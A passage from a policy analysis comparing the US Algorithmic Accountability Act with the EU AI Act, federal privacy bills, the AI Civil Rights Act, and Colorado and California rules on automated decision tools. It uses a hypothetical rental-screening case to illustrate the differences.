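They also criticised the bill for requiring companies to compare "performance" across groups without defining it. A lender could report that it approves the same share of applicants from every group without mentioning that it gives some groups smaller loans. There is also no one correct measure for the bill to require, because the common definitions of fairness conflict in all but trivial cases. Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants from one group would pay their rent reliably, and 60 of every 100 from another. With a perfect score, Northfield would accept exactly those people, but the impact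 ratio would be 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. To accept both groups equally often, Northfield would have to reject reliable tenants from one group or accept unreliable ones from the other.

Under the bill's current text, Northfield would choose its own measure and tell the FTC which one it chose. An FTC official could notice that Northfield had chosen a measure that suited it, but the bill gives no clear ground for objecting.

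Companies could also avoid the comparison by not collecting data on race or sex, since the duty covers only characteristics "for which the covered entity has information". The bill mentions estimating race from ZIP codes but doesn't require it. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, made such testing easier by letting more companies process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, under tight safeguards.

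Mökander and colleagues' last complaint was that the bill was vague. They accepted that Congress usually leaves details to agencies, but thought that repeating "to the extent possible" risked weakening the bill. The 2025 text still uses the phrase, although the duty to record and explain any omissions reduces that risk somewhat.

### The EU AI Act as it stands in December 2026

Mökander and colleagues compared the bill with a draft of the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices that the act bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, whereas the US bill bans nothing. The act also has a lower tier of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and rating people's credit, and this tier covers public bodies as well as companies. It doesn't name private renting, so RentGauge's score would count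 as high-risk only if regulators treated it as a credit score. The software that Northfield uses to choose whom to interview for jobs would clearly count.

The EU's "conformity assessment" relies more on self-assessment than its name suggests. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) check their own systems through "internal control" for most of the listed uses, including hiring, education and credit. Of the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. Separate rules apply to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The main difference from the US bill is that the provider must check its system against legal requirements, including data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and declare that it meets them.

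A provider can also conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, unless the system profiles individuals. Employers in New York City found a similar way out, but here the provider must document its reasoning, give that documentation to the authorities on request, and register the system. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

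The AI Act makes the distinction between developers and deployers that BSA wanted, and puts most of the work on developers. As a deployer in Europe, Northfield would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the software, keep the software's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it was using the software. It would not have to assess the effects on applicants, because Article 27 requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment" only from public bodies, private companies providing public services, and users of certain credit and insurance tools. Northfield would therefore have to do more under the US bill than under European law.

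A rejected job applicant would also learn different things from the two public registers. The EU register lists systems by provider, along with public bodies that use them, so she could look up the hiring software, but the register wouldn't show that Northfield used it. In the US repository she would find Northfield, but perhaps not the name of the software.

| | 2025 Senate bill | EU AI Act, high-risk uses |
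|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Critical decisions by larger companies and some of their suppliers | Listed uses of AI by companies of any size and public bodies, plus AI in some regulated products |
| Assessor | The company | The provider for most listed uses; outside bodies for some biometric systems and products |
| Publication | Limited facts about each company's use | Register of systems and their providers, with some entries closed to the public |
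| Penalties | More than $50,000 for each knowing violation | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, whichever is higher |

The EU's AI Act reduces the burden on small firms instead of exempting them. They can file simpler technical documents, and their maximum fine is the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover. The 2026 amendment extended both concessions to somewhat larger companies.

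None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the high-risk standards, on quality management. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and have only gained time.

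The delay also widens an exemption for older software. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without a conformity assessment. The US bill has no such exemption, so companies would have to assess the software they already use.

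## The bill's influence on later federal and state proposals

No version of Wyden's bill has passed, but parts of it have appeared in other bills. Its influence is hard to establish because lawmakers who regulate the same software tend to write similar rules, sometimes by copying an older law that the bill also drew on. A borrowing is documented if the wording matches or if specialists have identified it. A similar design alone doesn't show where a law's provisions came from. Some lawmakers have considered the assessment model and chosen a different approach.

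### Federal privacy bills

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a 2022 House bill on how companies handle personal data, "directly incorporates many of the algorithmic impact assessment components" of Wyden's bill, according to Oduro and colleagues. They made the remark in passing and did not compare the bills line by line, but it is plausible because Clarke sat on the committee that handled the ADPPA. MacCarthy had predicted in 2019 that the ideas in Wyden's bill would advance as part of a privacy law.

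The ADPPA would have required large companies to assess, every year, any algorithm that posed a "consequential risk of harm" and to send the FTC the whole assessment. Wyden's bill asks only for a summary report. The public would have seen less under the ADPPA than under Wyden's bill, because companies could have chosen whether to publish a summary and the FTC would not have had to build a repository. The ADPPA would also have banned companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate, which Wyden's bill does not.

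The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, while no committee has ever voted on Wyden's bill. The ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments probably advanced because they were part of a broader privacy bill. Both parties wanted a national privacy law, and many businesses wanted one set of rules instead of a different set in each state.

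Some supporters of assessments thought the committee had weakened them too much. *ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights*, a post on the advocacy blog The Nexus of Privacy, criticised the latest version of the ADPPA for no longer requiring independent auditors or researchers to do the assessments. The requirement also exempted government contractors and other service providers, and applied only to companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue. The blog also reported second-hand that BSA, the software trade group, had helped to weaken the civil-rights provisions.

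The ADPPA stalled mainly over preemption. It would have overridden many state privacy laws, and California had a strong one, approved by voters in 2020. The only two committee votes against the bill came from Californians. The Nexus of Privacy reported that California's governor, attorney general, legislative leaders and privacy agency had all written to the two House party leaders, Nancy Pelosi and Kevin McCarthy, who were also Californians. Pelosi, then the Speaker, never brought the bill to a floor vote. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee that would have handled the bill, also objected that its enforcement was too weak.

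Cantwell and the House committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. Their first draft kept the ban on discriminatory uses of data and the algorithm assessments, and added a right to opt out of some automated decisions. In June, House negotiators deleted all three to win Republican votes, which suggests that the assessments were among the first provisions they would give up. Civil-rights groups protested, House Republican leaders still opposed the bill, and the committee cancelled its vote.

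### The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act

Clarke also sponsors a much tougher bill, which she introduced on 2 December 2025 with 21 cosponsors. AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) reproduces the text as introduced. It also borrows from Wyden's bill, repeating parts of it almost word for word. For example, both require the FTC's annual report to describe "broad trends, aggregated statistics, and anonymized information", and their instructions for a searchable repository are nearly identical.

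Later proposals may also have influenced Wyden's bill. The Civil Rights Act regulates "covered algorithms", a term the ADPPA had used earlier, and Clarke's 2025 House version of the bill appears to have adopted the term too.

| | 2025 Senate bill (Wyden) | AI Civil Rights Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Larger companies and some of their suppliers | Companies of any size, including banks, and nonprofits |
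| Unequal results for protected groups | The company must test for them and try to fix serious harm | Illegal unless the company can justify them |
| Who assesses | The company | The company first, then an independent auditor if harm is plausible or has occurred |
| What the FTC receives | A summary report | The full assessment, or the company's reasons for finding no harm |
| What the public sees | A limited set of facts | Full assessments, without trade secrets or personal data |
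| Who can sue | The FTC and state officials | The FTC, state officials and individuals |
| New FTC staff | 75 | Up to 500 |

The ban on discriminatory effects is the biggest difference. Suppose RentGauge's score rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same rent record. Under Wyden's bill, Northfield would have to report the gap and try to reduce it. Under the Civil Rights Act, Northfield would have to prove that using the score was necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory purpose. Even then, it would break the law if another method could serve that purpose with a smaller gap.

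Selbst pointed out that applicants rarely know what alternatives a company had. The Civil Rights Act would help by requiring the auditor's report to describe alternative practices that would prevent or reduce harm. The company would also have to certify that the algorithm was unlikely to cause harm or a disparate impact, and that its likely benefits to the people affected outweighed the harms.

A company would choose and pay its own auditor, and would have to hire one only after deciding for itself that harm is plausible. Employers in New York City made similar decisions in their own favour. Unlike those employers, a company that found no plausible harm would have to send the FTC its reasons, so officials would have a list of such claims to check.

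The Civil Rights Act is also narrower than Wyden's bill in that it defines harm mainly as an adverse effect based on a protected characteristic, such as race, disability or source of income. If the score counted dismissed eviction cases against all renters equally, Northfield might find no "harm" and never call an auditor. A separate duty to use relevant and appropriate data might cover the problem, but Wyden's bill more directly addresses a system's effects on consumers in general.

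Dana, the rejected tenant, would gain most from the private right of action. She could sue over any violation, including a missing assessment, and a court could award her three times her losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever was greater, plus punitive damages and legal fees. She would first have to notify the FTC and her state's attorney general. Northfield couldn't enforce an arbitration clause she had signed with her application. A state attorney general could seek a penalty of $15,000 per violation or 4% of the company's average annual revenue, whichever was greater. For Northfield, 4% would be $3.2 million.

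These remedies address the complaint that Wyden's bill depends too much on officials, but they also give businesses much more reason to oppose the Civil Rights Act. No hearing or vote on it has come to light in 2026, and like Wyden's bill it expires with the current Congress. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, who introduced the first Senate version in 2024, included biased algorithms in an "AI accountability agenda" announced on 10 July 2026. *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agenda contains close to a dozen bills, but that its centrepiece concerns data centres. Companies would need the Federal Communications Commission to certify that a new data centre "will not harm the public interest" before building it.

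### Colorado passes an assessment law, then replaces it

Colorado came close to putting the design of Wyden's bill into practice. The state's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in a "consequential decision" about employment, housing, credit, education, health care and several other services. Companies using such a system had to assess it, or hire a contractor to do so, every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The attorney general could demand the assessments, but the public couldn't obtain them through an open-records request.

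The act resembles Wyden's bill even in details, such as keeping the records for three years after the system's last use. This doesn't prove borrowing, however, because the act doesn't mention the bill, and both could have taken phrases such as "similarly significant effect" from the European Union's 2016 data-protection law. Advocates may have helped to spread the shared design, since EPIC says it has supported "similar algorithmic safeguards" in numerous states.

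Colorado's act also went further than Wyden's bill in some ways. It required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and presumed that a company had done so if it followed the act's procedures. New had proposed a similar incentive for the FTC. The Colorado act would also have given rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible.

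The Colorado act's duties did not take effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024, and the duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The law firm Lathrop GPM notes that businesses criticised the act's impact assessments and broad risk-management duties. Legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to overturn the act, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

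Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, less than two weeks after its introduction. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34–1 in the state Senate and 57–6 in the House. The new law deliberately departs from the assessment model by removing a duty to assess that legislators had already enacted. They were revising their own act, not judging Wyden's bill, but the businesses that had objected to Colorado's assessments would have similar objections to his.

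Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) focuses on what companies must tell each other and the people they reject. RentGauge would have to give Northfield instructions for using its score and describe the score's known limitations and the types of data used to train it. Northfield would have to tell applicants that it used the score, and could do so through a prominent notice on its website.

If Northfield turned Dana down, it would have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the score played. She could ask for the name of the software, its developer, and the sources of the personal data, and so learn about RentGauge and the eviction records. She could correct a factual error, such as someone else's case listed as hers, but not the score itself. She could also ask for a review by a trained person with the power to overturn the decision, although Northfield would have to offer this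 only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Wyden's bill guarantees her none of these things. But Colorado no longer requires anyone to check whether the score leads to more frequent rejections of Black applicants. RentGauge must disclose the risks it knows about, but a developer that never tests its product has little to disclose. Dana might learn exactly why Northfield rejected her without learning that the same thing kept happening to other Black applicants. A rejected applicant with a discrimination claim would need both an explanation of the decision and a test of how the score affects different groups.

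Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. He will therefore depend on complaints, as New York City did, though Coloradans should know when software has affected them.

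People can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws. The new law makes courts divide the fault between developer and deployer, and voids contracts in which one of them agrees to cover the other's liability for discrimination. This divides responsibility more clearly than Wyden's bill does, and BSA had asked Congress for something similar.

The debate has since moved to the attorney general's rules. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' duties. The attorney general had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw replied that this promise doesn't bind future decisions. Crenshaw also asked for a published estimate of compliance costs and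 a narrower test of when software influences a decision.

EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay wanted stronger rules. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". Even after Colorado dropped the assessments, both sides kept arguing about coverage and loopholes, as they had over Wyden's bill.

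The new law's duties begin on 1 January 2027. xAI's case against the old act was still pending in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that the case could delay the new law too.

### California's bills and privacy rules

California's first attempt, Assembly Bill 13 of 2021, covered government use of automated decision systems, which Wyden's bill leaves out. It applied to companies bidding to sell these systems to state agencies. Oduro and colleagues explain that a bidder's impact assessment would have described how the system worked, its limitations, past and planned tests, and any potential disparate impact, and recommended ways to avoid that impact. A state could impose such terms as a customer without first deciding how to regulate every private company. The bill stalled in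 the state Senate in August 2021.

Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan then tried to regulate private companies, with AB 331 in 2023 and AB 2930 in 2024. Both would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to carry out impact assessments, and neither passed. These three bills share a design with Wyden's, but no source shows that they drew on it.

The state's privacy regulator got further by using powers it already had under the 2020 privacy law. Its rules require businesses to assess their use of automated technology for significant decisions, weighing the benefits against the risks to consumers' privacy. Businesses carry out these assessments themselves and, starting in 2028, must send the regulator basic information about them. Officials can demand the full reports, but the public doesn't see them. These rules also resemble Wyden's bill, but they more likely came from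 the 2020 privacy law.

Further rules on individual rights take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business must tell people before it uses the technology on them, and must offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. People can also ask how the technology processed their data and what result it produced. Dana could therefore ask for her score, a right that neither Wyden's bill nor Colorado's new law guarantees.

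But California's definition may exclude her case. The rules cover technology only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. They would not apply to Northfield if its leasing agent understood the score, considered it along with other relevant information, and had the authority to decide differently. In Colorado, a score is covered if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Wyden's bill is closer to Colorado's standard, since a score need only serve as "a basis" for the decision.

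California also exempts companies that have less than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle the data of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households, and don't earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's new law has no such exemption for smaller businesses.

| | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's 2026 law | California's privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The company using the system, or its contractor | Nobody | The business using the system |
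| Who sees the assessment | The attorney general, on request | No assessment to see | State officials, who get basic information and can demand the rest |
| Who enforces | The attorney general | The attorney general | The privacy regulator and the attorney general |
| Relation to Wyden's bill | Shared design | Deliberate departure | Shared design |
| Status in December 2026 | Repealed before it took effect | Begins 1 January 2027 | Assessment duty in force; notice, opt-out and appeal rights begin 1 January 2027 |

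### The federal effort to override state AI laws

While states were writing these rules, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 that July. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

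An executive order can make a state law harder to defend, though it can't repeal one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes Colorado's rewrite to growing worries about overregulation and cites the administration's campaign as one sign of them. The campaign's effect is hard to separate from the effects of xAI's lawsuit and two years of complaints from businesses.

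Only Congress or the courts could remove the state laws altogether. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) reported that a federal bill to override them was stuck in committee in June 2026, though its headline gives a start date that Colorado had already abandoned. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan was still telling companies to be ready for both states' rules on 1 January.

Wyden's bill expressly preserves state law, but that clause would not stop Congress from passing a separate law that overrides state rules on automated decisions. People in Colorado could then lose their rights to an explanation and a human review, and Wyden's bill would not replace either. Depending on how Congress wrote the separate law, it might also override local protections such as New York City's Local Law 144.

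If Congress overrode state rules, the bill would become more important, because it could then be the main remaining source of any duty to test this software. State attorneys general could still enforce it, since they would be suing under federal law. But the bill would also be harder to pass. In 2022, businesses had a reason to accept assessments as part of the ADPPA, because the same law would have spared them from differing state rules. A separate override would give them that benefit without requiring assessments.

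The sponsors could offer a similar trade by dropping the clause that protects state law. That might attract some Republicans and business groups, but the bill would probably lose support in California, as the ADPPA did. In its current form, the bill would add a federal duty to whatever each state requires, which gives businesses little reason to help it pass.
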